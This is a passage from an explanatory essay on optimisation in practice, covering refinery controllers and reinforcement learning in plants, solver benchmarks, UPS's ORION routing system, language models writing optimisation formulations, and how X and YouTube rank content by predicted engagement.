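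Engineers also deliberately make controllers less aggressive, because an aggressive controller can do badly when its model is wrong. In the one-valve tank, raising the penalty on control action from u² to 6u² lowers the gain from 0.618 to one third. If the model is correct, the lower gain raises the total penalty, measured by the original formula, from about 162 to 200. But if the valve is four times as strong as the model assumes, the higher gain sends the level from 10 centimetres above the target to 14.7 below it and then 21.7 above, and the swings keep growing. With the lower gain, the level goes to 3.3 below and 1.1 above, and settles. Several commercial products have a similar setting that penalises large moves, which engineers use to get better results from the real plant at the expense of some performance in the model.

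### Counting the installations

Qin and Badgwell surveyed MPC vendors, who reported more than 4,600 applications installed up to 1999, over twice as many as in a survey five years earlier. Refining accounted for 67 per cent of those that the survey could classify by industry. The largest application was at a plant making olefins, the raw materials of many plastics, where a single controller managed 603 measured outputs by adjusting 283 inputs. Even in this narrow domain, specialists disagreed about how much one optimiser should control. AspenTech, which supplied the olefins controller, preferred one large controller wherever possible, while other vendors preferred to divide a plant into meaningful parts.

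The total is rough because each vendor decided for itself what counted as an application, which might be a controller for an entire chemical plant or for a single variable. A vendor might also count an engine controller once even if it had sold thousands of copies. The survey left out systems that companies such as ExxonMobil, DuPont and Eastman Chemical had installed themselves. Badgwell was at Rice University during the survey but had joined AspenTech by the time the paper appeared. These problems cast little doubt on the finding that explicit optimisers were running in thousands of places by the end of the 1990s. Craig and colleagues, writing about a decade later, called MPC a standard technology in several industries and put typical cost reductions in refining and petrochemicals at 10 to 20 per cent.

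A later survey asked about importance instead of numbers. Members of the Industry Committee of the International Federation of Automatic Control (IFAC) rated the impact of various control technologies on industry and guessed what it would be five years later. IFAC published the results in a 2019 newsletter.

| Technology | Rated its impact high | Expected high impact in five years |
|---|---|---|
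| PID control | 91% | 78% |
| Model predictive control | 62% | 85% |
| Robust control | 26% | 42% |
| Nonlinear control | 21% | 42% |
| Adaptive control | 18% | 44% |

Robust control is designed to tolerate a stated amount of model error, and adaptive control revises its settings as the system changes. The committee regretted that these "crown jewels of control theory" scored so low. It had included PID, which is not an advanced method, only for comparison.

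These percentages are the opinions of people with a stake in the field, and they do not measure how many machines use each method. The 85 per cent is a forecast by people who would like advanced control to succeed. *Industry engagement with control research* (Samad, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) reports that the committee had 95 members in October 2019, of whom 52 worked in industry and 37 in universities. IFAC's own national and technical bodies had nominated many of them.

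### Why most loops have no optimiser

A PID controller compares a measurement with its target and calculates an adjustment from the error e:

u(t) = K_p e(t) + K_i ∫e(t)dt + K_d de(t)/dt.

The first term responds to the present error. The second adds up past errors, so it eventually corrects fully for a small leak in the tank. The third responds to how fast the error is changing and can damp the swings. An engineer chooses the three constants, and the controller never compares possible actions.

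*A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) confirms that PID still dominates the lowest level of control. One reason, according to *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025), is that most chemical processes run close to a steady state, where a linear approximation is good enough. PID also usually needs no process model, and its tuning rules are well established. Its weakness is that it can keep a process within limits only indirectly, through careful tuning.

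A controller that doesn't optimise can perform almost as well as one that does. *On the Standard Performance Criteria for Applied Control Design* (2025) compares several controllers and finds that MPC with constraints did best. A PID controller with a correction for saturated actuators also did well, and it has only three main constants to set. A controller trained by a machine-learning method took several days to tune. The tank example suggests why PID can come so close to MPC. The optimal rule for the tank is to remove 61.8 per cent of the error each minute. This is a PID rule with only the proportional term, so an engineer could find it by trial and error without writing down an objective.

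The prevalence of PID is poor evidence that maximising is hard, because most loops only have to hold one quantity steady and an optimiser would add little. Companies do pay for optimisers where profit depends on many variables and limits at once. Craig and colleagues think advanced control has had its greatest effect in refining and petrochemicals because margins there can be so thin that even small improvements in performance matter.

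Most of the effort in industrial optimal control goes into the model. The trade magazine PTQ's *Refining India 2025* (2025) puts a typical advanced control project at seven to eight months, with extensive step tests, in which engineers change one input at a time and record how the plant responds. Once people have spent months specifying the optimisation problem, an MPC program may solve it every minute for years, but the model needs upkeep. *In-Situ Model Validation for Continuous Processes Using In-Network Computing* (2025) recommends regular checks, because control can suffer when the model no longer represents the process well.

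### Reinforcement learning in plants and data centres

**Reinforcement learning** (RL) trains a controller by trial and error. A program tries actions, receives a numerical reward or cost, and gradually improves its policy, the rule that turns states into actions. *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) treats RL and MPC as two ways of approximately solving the same Markov decision process. MPC suits problems where measurements are scarce but a convenient model exists, and RL suits those where engineers can generate plenty of training data. If the model is right, MPC can also guarantee that a system stays within its limits, while RL struggles with safety.

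An untrained RL agent cannot safely practise on a working gas plant, so the training data usually come from a simulator. The Japanese control company Yokogawa (2025) trained several agents this way for Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. The agents directly control the unit that removes acid gases from natural gas with amine, a liquid that the plant cleans with steam and reuses. Yokogawa tested the agents in the simulator, introduced them in three phases and kept the safety functions of the existing control system. Initial results showed that amine and steam use fell by 10 to 15 per cent and electricity use by about 5 per cent, and that operators intervened less often. The evaluation was still under way, and the figures do not show how well a well-tuned MPC program would have done on the same unit.

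In an earlier trial in 2022, Yokogawa's algorithm ran two valves on a distillation column at a Japanese chemical plant for 35 days, and the plant later adopted it permanently. The algorithm used 40 per cent less steam than manual control to keep the liquid at the right level, according to Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026). Manual control is a weak baseline, since a conventional automatic controller might have saved much of the same steam. The method has since moved beyond one-off projects, and in November 2026 Yokogawa began selling a version of CENTUM, its main control system, with AI functions as standard.

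Refineries also use learned controllers. The American company Imubit had more than 90 AI applications running in large plants by September 2024, and its customers included seven of the ten largest US refiners, according to company figures in Hydrocarbon Processing's *Imubit launches closed loop AI optimization solution powered by reinforcement learning* (2024). The company also claimed an extra 30 to 50 cents of margin per barrel. Imubit's *Software from the Leaders in Closed Loop AI Optimization* describes a simulator trained on years of plant data and a neural network trained in that simulator for the equivalent of more than 10,000 years. Imubit sends the network's targets to the plant's existing control system minute by minute, within limits set by engineers, and operators can take over at any time.

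The evidence from data centres is weaker than the publicity suggests. *Agile Reinforcement Learning through Separable Neural Architecture and Applications* (2026) puts cooling at between 7 and 30 per cent of a data centre's energy use, and observes that thousands of trial runs are impractical for operators when each one represents a year of simulated operation. Studies of RL for cooling have reported savings in the low double digits, but against hand-chosen settings, as *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) points out. That review adds that simplified assumptions inflate simulation results, and that learned controllers have performed worse in the field when conditions changed.

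*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count Google's data centres, the usual success story, as confirmed RL without a public primary source showing that the controller was not predictive control. The doubt is reasonable because Google researchers published a 2018 paper called *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, which *Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites. The survey does count live experiments on the cooling systems of two commercial buildings, where an RL controller chose twelve temperature and flow settings and switched equipment on and off. The controller's reward was the negative of the energy used in each five-minute step.

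Training uses a simulator, or recorded data from which a program can learn a model, instead of a model written by an engineer. This weakens the supplied model as a mark of a narrow maximiser. The other marks mostly remain, because people still choose the valves, the reward and the limits. The trained controller may not be a maximiser in the strict sense, because it may not search at all, and neither does the LQR.

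Researchers often combine the methods instead of replacing one with another. Bloor and colleagues describe RL systems that tune PID controllers, update an MPC model as a catalyst wears out, or choose economic targets for an MPC program to follow within safe limits. The practical reason they give for these hybrids is that standard RL has no built-in guarantee of stability.

The most general AI systems have so far had less direct control over industrial equipment. In Control Global's *AI algorithm helps optimize AGR, and save amine, steam and power*, Karthik Gopalakrishnan of Yokogawa describes generative AI as a source of recommendations for operators, "though not yet for closed-loop control". Even Yokogawa's specialised algorithm worked through a human at a brewery near Kyoto. It worked out a temperature schedule in simulation that cut fermentation from 336 hours to 240, but the brewmaster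 reviewed the schedule, set the temperatures by hand and tasted the beer.

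## Solver benchmarks and company reports: optimisation in planning and logistics

Most refinery controllers solve convex problems, but companies that plan deliveries, staff shifts or production runs usually face integer programs. They use a **solver**, software that finds the best solution to a mathematically stated problem or bounds how far its answer is from the best.

### Branch and bound

The van with the 10-kilogram limit was an easy case, because the first ceiling of £14.60 was enough to prove that £14 was the best possible. Suppose instead that the van can carry 7 kilograms, and the three parcels earn £10, £7 and £6 and weigh 5, 4 and 3 kilograms. If the company could cut parcels up, it would earn the most, £14, by taking the £10 parcel and two thirds of the £6 one. No load of whole parcels earns that much, but the solver hasn't yet ruled one out.

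The solver uses **branch and bound**. It splits the problem into cases, starting with whether the van takes the £6 parcel, and calculates an upper limit for each case by again allowing fractions.

| Case | Best load with fractions allowed | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing decided | £10 parcel, two thirds of £6 parcel | £14 |
| Leave the £6 parcel | £10 parcel, half of £7 parcel | £13.50 |
| Take the £6 parcel | £6 parcel, four fifths of £10 parcel | £14 |
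| Take the £6 and £10 parcels | none: they weigh 8 kilograms | – |
| Take the £6 parcel, leave the £10 one | £6 and £7 parcels | £13 |

The last case produces a load of whole parcels worth £13. The second case has a ceiling of £13.50, and payments come in whole pounds, so it can't contain anything better than £13. The solver can therefore prune it, which means discarding it without splitting it further. No other cases are left, which proves that £13 is the best. Pruning saves little work with three parcels, but fifty parcels allow about 1.1 quadrillion loads, and pruning one case near the top of the tree can remove a quarter or half of them.

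A solver can also stop early. The **optimality gap** is the difference between the value of the best solution found so far and the highest remaining ceiling, usually given as a percentage of that value. If the solver starts with the £10 parcel alone, the gap is £4, or 40 per cent. Once it has found the £13 load, but before it uses the fact about whole pounds, the gap is 50p, or about 4 per cent. Companies often stop the solver when the gap is small. If a plan earns £1 million and the gap is 1 per cent, a perfect plan would earn at most £10,000 more, which may be less than the likely error in the sales forecast.

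### Twenty years of faster solvers

Much of the progress in solvers has come from making the search tree smaller. In the example, the £10 parcel is too heavy to travel with either of the others. A solver that detects this can add two constraints, one for each forbidden pair. These exclude the misleading fractional loads without excluding any possible load of whole parcels. The first ceiling then falls from £14 to £13, and the problem needs no branching.

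Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022), in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, measured the combined effect of many such improvements. They ran solvers from around 2001 and around 2020 on the same modern computer and compared the fastest solver from each period on each problem. The newer algorithms were about 9 times as fast on linear programs and about 50 times as fast on integer programs. By running old code on both an old and a new machine, they also estimated that hardware had become about 20 times as fast. The total speedup was therefore about 180 times for linear programs and 1,000 times for integer programs.

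The speedups varied enormously around these averages. On one problem, an old solver on an old computer examined 28,354 cases and took more than 32 hours, while a new solver on a new computer examined one case and took less than three seconds. The factor of 50 also excludes problems that only the new solvers could finish. Of the 240 benchmark problems in MIPLIB 2017, a standard collection that draws on real applications, 149 could not be solved by any old solver, even with a full day on the modern machine. The new solvers typically took under two minutes on these.

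Some of this progress may reflect the choice of test problems. Vendors tune their products on MIPLIB, which favours newer products. Koch and colleagues also show that the same comparison can give a factor of 37 or 8,125, depending on how one counts unfinished problems. They point out that people write models to suit the solvers they have, so the collections under-represent models that no solver can handle.

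Hans Mittelmann of Arizona State University has publicly compared solvers for decades. The March 2026 update of Mittelmann's *Benchmarking Optimization Software* (2019) gives each solver two hours for each of the 240 MIPLIB problems. The commercial solver COPT finished 219, and the open-source solver SCIP finished 136. Linear programs can be far larger. Running on a graphics chip, COPT solved one with 201 million variables to the benchmark's tolerance in less than 12 minutes.

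These tables leave out some of the leading products. In 2018 the vendor Gurobi used results on 99 selected problems to advertise its solver as 2.69 times as fast as IBM's, and later apologised. IBM and another competitor had their results removed. Gurobi eventually returned, but withdrew in August 2024, according to Mittelmann's *Benchmarks for Optimization Software*. In the 2023 results, Gurobi solved 227 of the 240 problems, more than any other solver listed.

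Another of Mittelmann's 2026 tests measures how quickly solvers find good solutions, whether or not they can prove them optimal. A composite of the average commercial solver found a workable solution to 227 of 233 problems and proved the optimum for 180. Nvidia's cuOpt, running on a graphics chip, found solutions to 225 but proved only 57 optimal. A business that needs a decent plan by morning can therefore use solvers on many problems even when they can't prove the plan optimal. For planning problems that somebody has already written down, computing a solution is now mostly easy in practice, though solvers still fail on some.

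### UPS's delivery routes

*UPS Optimizes Delivery Routes* (Holland, Levis and colleagues, 2017), written entirely by UPS employees, is an unusually frank account of what it took the American parcel company to turn an algorithm into a working system. The system, ORION (On-Road Integrated Optimization and Navigation), gives each of the company's 55,000 US drivers a sequence for the day's stops, usually 140 to 160 of them.

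UPS could write the routing problem as an integer program, but solving it took too long. The company knows the full list of stops for certain only when the van is loaded, and the driver leaves right away. One wasted minute per driver per day would cost UPS $15 million a year. ORION therefore uses a **heuristic**, a method that looks for good answers quickly without proving that they are the best. It tries many changes to a route, such as cutting it in a few places and joining the pieces in a different order. It also uses simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse route so that the search doesn't get stuck on one that no small change improves.

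The first version of UPS's routing software appeared to offer savings in the laboratory. A team then spent several months following its routes in a car and concluded that drivers couldn't use them. UPS halted the tests and said it would shut the project down unless it proved its value within 12 months.

The routes changed too much from day to day for drivers, who relied on regular habits such as avoiding a school when the children come out. The algorithm also ignored how workers had loaded the van, so drivers lost time hunting for parcels. It scheduled deliveries to businesses late in the day, when drivers were supposed to be collecting parcels from them. The maps had wrong locations for some customers and wrong times for some drives. The map faults were model error, but most of the others came from rules missing from the formulation. A better search would not have fixed these faults, because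 it would still have been solving the wrong problem.

Those rules were hard to add because UPS, after about a century of delivering parcels, had written down few rules for what made a good route. The team spent months building routes by hand, starting with several days of data from a single van route. Everyone agreed that routes should be consistent, but the operations researchers and the industrial engineers argued over what this meant, and the work stalled for a while. They resolved this by using the "base route", a standard path through each area that planners already maintained. From past deliveries, the team worked out a range of positions for each customer in the day's order, such as third to tenth, and penalised routes that put the customer outside it.

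The published version of the new objective is to minimise

Σ c_ij x_ij + Σ_k (wW_k + l_k T_k + e_k E_k + f_k F_k).

Here x_ij is 1 if the driver goes directly from customer i to customer j, and c_ij is the cost of doing so. For each customer k, W_k is the time the driver spends waiting and T_k is how late the delivery is. E_k and F_k count how many places too early or too late the customer comes in the order. The other letters are cost weights. If a customer should come between third and tenth but comes fourteenth, this adds 4f_k to the cost. The team also raised c_ij for trips that involve left turns or zigzagging across a busy street, because these probably cause more accidents.

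In October 2007, UPS's vice president of industrial engineering went on a demonstration ride. Halfway through, he stopped the ride to ask whether the company had spent years telling drivers to do the wrong thing and rewarding them for it.

### Where the work went

ORION's computers can calculate 30,000 routes a minute, enough to cover the fleet's 55,000 routes in about two minutes. Preparing one route for the system took a member of staff six days on average, including correcting UPS's data and maps and training people. At that rate, preparing all the routes would take 330,000 working days. During the rollout, 700 people worked full time on deployment, with another 100 in support.

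Much of the preparation went into the maps. Commercial maps weren't precise enough, so UPS bought one and corrected it using GPS readings from vans and drivers' handheld computers. The first estimate was 17 days of preparation per route, which made the project hard to justify. Better editing tools cut this to six days.

UPS also had to persuade its staff. Managers played a computer game in which they tried to beat the algorithm, and every driver had to take two simulated ORION rides in the van. A delivery centre had to show improved performance for at least two weeks before the deployment team could leave. To limit the disruption, UPS restricted ORION to planning each van's route and let its existing system keep assigning parcels to vans, although the two decisions affect each other and researchers usually optimise them together.

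The search was also difficult, because no published method was fast enough and fitting the consistency rules into the heuristic took a lot of experimenting. But the company could reuse the algorithm on every route, while it had to repeat the data work and training for each one.

Holland and colleagues put the cost of developing and deploying ORION at $295 million. A summary by the operations research society INFORMS, *UPS On-Road Integrated Optimization and Navigation (ORION) Project*, gives $250 million. By December 2015 the system had saved $320 million by UPS's estimate, and the company expected to save $300 million to $400 million a year once every driver had it. A UPS finance unit with no stake in the project checked the benefits, but these are still the company's own figures, and the paper by Holland and colleagues was an entry for an industry award. The figures also can't show how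 much of the saving came from optimising and how much from better maps, updated records and retrained drivers, which arrived at the same time. Still, UPS kept expanding the system for eight years and sped up the rollout after seeing the results, which suggests that it did save money.

Holland and colleagues admit that the finished system still missed things a person would easily notice and that some drivers could outperform it.

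### Language models that write the formulation

If formulation takes most of the work, a machine that could do it would make optimisers much easier to build. Since about 2022, researchers have been testing whether language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can turn a plain-English description of a problem into variables, constraints, an objective and solver code.

*ORGEval* (2025) tested leading models on a benchmark called Bench4Opt, and the best two got 54.8 per cent of the formulations right. One of them, Claude Opus 4, got 60 per cent right when the description was neatly structured and 49 per cent when it wasn't. People also found the task hard. *OptiMind* (2025) reports errors in half the test problems of one widely used benchmark and 41 per cent of those in another, including missing data, wrong answers and confusion over whether fractions were allowed. Optimisation experts took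 a month to correct the benchmarks. Earlier tests may therefore have marked some of the models' correct answers as wrong.

Scores in 2026 depend heavily on what the test measures. *Right Answers, Costly Models* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 561 expert-checked problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 91.3 per cent and GPT-5.5 solved 79.7 per cent. Most of each model's correct programs ran more slowly than an expert's version. In one production-planning problem, GPT-5.5's formulation took the solver 236 times as long as the expert's. But the models' correct programs needed less solver time overall than conventional formulations, so the faster expert versions used specialised techniques.

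Turning a plain description into an optimisation model is much harder at industrial size. For *Constructing Industrial-Scale Optimization Modeling Benchmark*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2026) took 223 real models from MIPLIB 2017 and worked backwards to write a plain description of each. The systems they tested had a typical accuracy of about 22 per cent, compared with 94 per cent on the easiest older benchmark. The older problems often had between 4 and 120 variables and constraints, while industrial ones can have a million.

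In *ORAgentBench*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2026) set AI agents tasks closer to a consultant's job. Each agent had a written brief, several data files and 45 minutes to write a program that produced an actual plan. The best agent, using GPT-5.4, passed 35.5 per cent of 107 tasks and 20.6 per cent of the hard ones. The pass mark was so strict that if the reference plan cost £1,020 and no plan could cost less than £1,000, an agent's plan had to cost less than £1,024. Many plans broke no rules but weren't good enough to pass. Even so, 54.8 per cent of the failures across all the agents began in the modelling, often because the agent missed an operational rule.

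A formulation can easily leave out a constraint, as a factory example in Fu, Huang and colleagues' *Opti-Agent-Bench* (2026) shows. A line can process 500 metres of packaging film per shift. The manager adds, almost as an afterthought, that the inspectors can check only 200 metres and the rest has to wait. If the formulation omits the inspection limit, the factory will promise customers far more film than it can ship.

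The solver gives no warning of such an omission. In the tests by Li, Huang and colleagues, the solver reported an optimal solution for 4,602 programs, but 338 of those answers were wrong because it had correctly solved an incorrect formulation. *OptArgus* (2026) found hidden errors even in formulations whose final number was right, at rates from 1 to 31 per cent depending on the model. Among the general-purpose models it tested, the objective was wrong in at most 2.7 per cent of formulations, while the variables, which define what the solver may choose, were wrong in 9.5 to 39 per cent. Writing down the objective may be easy here because the problem description usually gives it.

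Companies have since released stronger models than the ones in these studies, so the scores show what models could do in early and mid-2026 rather than a limit. A more lasting problem is that the tests supply a description containing everything the model needs. *Let's Have a Conversation* (2026) objects that this kind of translation cannot discover what the decision-maker wants when the description is incomplete or still changing. In 2007, UPS couldn't have given a language model a correct description of a good route, because its own experts were still arguing about what one was. An AI agent might have helped by questioning drivers or studying their past routes, but a high score on these benchmarks is little evidence that it would have succeeded.

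Progress here matters for general maximisers as well as for the cost of planning software. The first two marks of a narrow maximiser are that people supply its options and that people supply its model. A system that could reliably formulate problems in any domain and pass them to a solver would no longer need people to do either. The 2026 systems can do part of this for small, fully described problems, but people still choose which problem to solve and what counts as a good answer.

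## Published code and papers: how recommenders rank by predicted engagement

A **recommender** is a program that chooses which posts, videos or products a person sees, and in what order. The big ones mostly rank by predicted **engagement**, meaning recorded behaviour such as clicks, replies and viewing time. UPS's experts spent months arguing about what makes a good delivery route, whereas a social media company usually judges what makes a good feed with a one-line formula, applied each time somebody opens its app.

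### From a few thousand posts to thirty-five

X, formerly Twitter, is the easiest company to study because it has published so much of its code. It released a new version of its ranking system in January 2026, and its owner, Elon Musk, promised an update every four weeks, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026).

In its May documentation, X (2026) describes how it builds the "For You" feed. One program supplies recent posts from accounts the user follows. Another finds posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. It represents the user and each post as a list of numbers, and picks the posts whose numbers best match the user's. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and posts from blocked accounts.

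A neural network adapted from Grok-1, a language model made by Musk's AI company, reads the user's recent likes, replies and shares. It then estimates the probability that the user will like, reply to, report or otherwise respond to each remaining post. The system combines these probabilities into a score for each post and sorts the posts by score. A final check removes spam and gore. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, one programmer's AI-assisted reading of the code, reports that of a few thousand candidates, 50 survive the ranking and 35 reach the screen. The other 15 are spares to replace any posts that the final check removes.

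That check is stricter for posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. For these, X also uses its broadest spam detector, which catches many posts that aren't spam, because wrongly hiding a post matters less when the user never asked to see its author. A post can therefore reach its author's followers and nobody else.

### The score

For a post with possible reactions i, the formula is

score = Σ wᵢ P(i),

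where P(i) is the predicted probability of the reaction and wᵢ is a weight that the company's staff choose. Suppose post A has a 10 per cent chance of a like and a 1 per cent chance of a reply, while post B has a 4 per cent chance of a like and a 3 per cent chance of a reply. If a like counts 1 and a reply counts 10, A scores 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20 and B scores 0.04 + 0.30 = 0.34, so B goes first. If both count 1, A wins by 0.11 to 0.07. The order flips when a reply is worth exactly three likes. The predictions are the same throughout, and only the staff's opinion of replies has changed.

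The score is an expected value. If a like earns one point and a reply earns ten, B will earn 0.34 points on average. X's ranker therefore applies the rule of an expected-utility maximiser, but only to the narrow question of how one person will react to one post. The search is also very easy, because the ranker can score every candidate and sort them, whereas a delivery solver has too many possible routes to list.

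In August 2026 X published the weights it was using. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, lists them.

| Predicted reaction | Weight |
|---|---|
| Copy the link to share it | 20 |
| Reply, quote, or send in a private message | 5 |
| Follow the author | 4 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Like | 0.5 |
| Open a photo or video | 0.05 |
| Block the author | −31.2 |
| Press "not interested" | −43.2 |
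| Mute the author | −58.8 |
| Report the post | −234 |

People quickly divided the report weight, 234, by the like weight, 0.5, and wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. X's developers added a comment to the code the next day to correct this. The weights multiply predicted probabilities for one viewer, and the formula doesn't count reports that other people have already made. A report is also, on average, more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so the average report term subtracts less than half (468/1,000) of what the like term adds.

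Rare reactions can still decide a close ranking. With the August weights, A scores 0.10 and B scores 0.17. If the network predicts a 1 in 1,000 chance that the user will report B, and no chance for A, B falls to −0.064 and ranks below A. A chance of 3 in 10,000 is enough to bring them level. The ranking can therefore depend on how well the network estimates the probability of very rare events, which is hard for any statistical model.

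### Where the weights come from

The weights vary partly because a rare reaction needs a large weight to affect the ranking. The rest of the variation reflects X's judgement about which reactions matter. Each predicted second of viewing adds only 0.004 to a post's score, so it takes 125 predicted seconds to match a like predicted with certainty. X evidently values conversation and sharing more than viewing time.

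The ranker Twitter published in 2023 favoured conversation even more. It predicted 15 kinds of engagement and gave a like a weight of 0.5 and a reply 13.5, according to *Engagement Weight Calculator*. A reply that the post's author then engaged with had a weight of 75, according to a list Social Media Today took from the company's documentation. Secondary accounts of these weights don't always agree. CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm* equates a reply with 27 retweets, but 13.5 is 27 times the weight of a like, so the figure may refer to likes instead.

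Facebook made a similar choice in 2018, when it began to rank posts by what it called "meaningful social interactions". In 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported the weights, citing internal documents. A like counted 1 point, an emoji reaction (including anger) 5 and a substantial comment 30. Facebook cut the anger emoji's weight to zero in 2020. A prediction that somebody will comment doesn't distinguish a friendly comment from a furious one. 404 Media's *X's algorithm feeds off ragebait and impacts Democrats more, study finds* (2026) reports a similar problem on X.

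Published code has limits as evidence. CSMaP pointed out that the 2023 release lacked key parameters and the trained model's weights. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published* doubts that a partial release can settle suspicions about whose posts X promotes. The August 2026 release is much fuller, and Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* quotes a report that the codebase grew 10 to 15 times larger. But outsiders still don't have the data, and they can't check that X uses the published version to choose their posts. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* argues that data matters much more than code, because two different algorithms trained on the same data will behave more alike than one algorithm trained on two sets of data.

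### Departing from the maximum

X doesn't simply show the posts with the highest sums. It multiplies a stranger's post by 0.75, and it marks down repeated posts by one author. The (k+1)th post from the same person keeps a fraction

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5ᵏ

of its score, which gives 100 per cent for the first, 62.5 for the second and 43.75 for the third. If B were its author's third post in the feed, its 0.17 would shrink to 0.074 and A would go first. The system may also lift one post by a little-known author to around the fifteenth place, so that new people get a chance. Another step separates posts that resemble each other, and the advertising software can then reorder the feed again so that advertisements don't appear beside something unpleasant.

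Some of these rules correct a weakness in the formula. Choosing the posts with the highest individual scores gives the best feed only if each post's value doesn't depend on the posts around it. Ten nearly identical jokes may each score well, but few people would want to see all ten. X designed its network to score each post independently of the others, so the scores don't account for repetition. Independent scoring also keeps the scores stable enough to reuse, and for three minutes after building a feed the system may refresh it from stored scores instead of calculating new ones.

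In May, X announced that it had removed every hand-engineered feature and most rules of thumb from the system. That fairly describes how the system predicts reactions, but the August files show that the later steps still depend on dozens of hand-picked numbers.

### Greedy and long-horizon ranking

A **greedy** recommender picks whatever scores best now, without accounting for how its choice affects later visits. Its objective can still be sensible. YouTube's ranking used to reward clicks, which favoured videos with misleading titles. In 2016, Covington, Adams and Sargin of Google described its replacement, a model trained to predict viewing time for each appearance of a video on the page. In training, they weighted each click by the time watched and gave each video that was shown but not clicked a weight of one.

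Suppose YouTube shows a cooking lesson 1,000 times, and 20 people click and watch for five minutes each. The model learns the ratio of minutes watched to ignored showings, 100/980, or about 0.102, which is close to the true average of 0.1 minutes per showing. A video with a misleading title, also shown 1,000 times, gets 50 clicks, but its viewers leave after half a minute, so its ratio is 25/950, or about 0.026. Ranking by clicks would put the misleading video first, but ranking by viewing time puts the lesson first because its ratio is about four times as high.

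This is still greedy. Suppose prank clips hold a viewer for 10 minutes a day and bring them back the next day with probability 0.5, while cooking lessons hold the viewer for 8 minutes and bring them back with probability 0.9. If the viewer always gets the same kind of video, the expected total viewing time V satisfies a small version of Bellman's equation, V = m + pV, where m is the minutes per visit and p is the probability of another. The expected total is 10/(1 − 0.5) = 20 minutes for the pranks and 8/(1 − 0.9) = 80 minutes for the lessons, but a greedy ranker shows the pranks because they hold the viewer longer today.

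Some companies do optimise over sequences of recommendations. In 2019 Minmin Chen and colleagues at Google described a reinforcement learning system that chose among millions of YouTube videos. Its reward included what the viewer did over the following four to ten hours. The system learned from records that earlier recommenders had produced, so the researchers had to correct for which videos those recommenders tended to show. If the old system had shown a video 1 per cent of the time and the new one would show it 3 per cent of the time, that record counted roughly three times as much in training. In live tests, the full method raised viewing time by just under 1 per cent.

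Planning a whole page is harder, because there are about 10³⁰ ways to arrange ten videos chosen from a thousand. Eugene Ie and colleagues, also at Google, got round this in 2019 by assuming that a viewer picks at most one video from the page and that only this video affects what happens later. The page's long-run value is then

Σ P(viewer picks i) × Q(i),

where Q(i) is the total engagement expected from watching video i and everything after it. This is nearly the greedy formula again, with long-run values in place of immediate ones. They tested the method on live YouTube traffic. Facebook had reported in 2018 that it used reinforcement learning to decide when to send notifications, and in 2023 researchers at Kuaishou, a Chinese video app, described a deployed system that learned to shorten the time until a user's next visit.

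More recently, companies have begun to replace the separate stages with one network. Kuaishou's OneRec, introduced in 2025, gives each video a short code and generates a list of codes, much as a language model generates words. Its developers then train it to produce lists that score highly on a separate model of user preferences. By the middle of that year, it handled about a quarter of the requests on Kuaishou's main apps. A system like this puts together a session as a whole, so it is less greedy than X's network, which is related to a chatbot but still scores posts one at a time. It is also less clearly a maximiser in the sense of searching for the highest score, since much of the optimising happened in training.

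These examples show that long-horizon recommenders work at commercial scale. Their horizons (hours, a session or the time until the next visit) are still short compared with the years over which a person's tastes or opinions might change.

### The company as optimiser

The company sets the ranker's weights and keeps changing them. To decide whether to raise the weight on a reply from 5 to 6, staff can run an **A/B test**, in which they randomly give some users the new weight, leave the rest on the old one, and compare how the two groups behave over the following weeks. If they keep the better weight and repeat the process with other changes, the company gradually improves whatever it measures. Covington and colleagues described YouTube's final ranking objective as constantly adjusted using live A/B tests. X's published settings also vary between experimental groups.

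X's code releases show some of the hill-climbing. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick used an AI model to read each release and tracked the weight on "not interested".

| 2026 | Weight on "not interested" | Increase in the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| August | −43.2 | none yet |
| Late September | −47.52 | 10.0% |
| Mid-October | −52.272 | 10.0% |
| Early November | −53.07 | 1.5% |
| Early December | −55.72 | 5.0% |

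The round percentages look like somebody turning a dial and watching what happens, and much less like a calculation of the best value.

The weights are also easy to misread. Multiplying them all by the same positive number leaves every ranking unchanged, so only their ratios matter. Between August and December, the weight of a like rose from 0.5 to 0.708. The penalty for a "not interested" rose proportionally less, so it offset 79 likes in December, down from 86 in August. The penalty became harsher relative to a copied link, whose weight stayed at 20.

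Staff change other parts of the system as well as the weights. In July, Moon (2026) reported in *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow* that X was boosting replies from people the reader knows. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* reports that X also raised the weight on a predicted reply from 5 to 20 for original posts by people who follow each other. This would raise B's score from 0.17 to 0.62 but do little for a friend's post that nobody is likely to answer. Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* reported that Musk announced two more changes in October.

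The company has a much longer horizon than its ranker. If a new weight made people more likely to return two months later, a long enough test would detect the effect, and the company could adopt the weight even if nobody understood why it worked. A ranker that predicts only the next reaction can therefore use weights that the company chose for their long-term effects.

X's code includes a filter written for Brazil's 2026 elections, because of that country's electoral law, and rules to satisfy advertisers. X has also offered to consider code changes submitted by the public. These other influences make it too simple to call the company a maximiser. The releases show what staff changed but not the test results or arguments behind each change, so outsiders can't write down a single quantity that X as a whole is trying to increase.

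### Controllers, planners and feeds

The five marks of a narrow maximiser show how a feed ranker resembles industrial optimisers and where it differs.

| Mark | Refinery controller (MPC) | UPS's route planner | X's ranker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed options | Valve moves within limits | Orders of the day's stops | Posts that other people have written |
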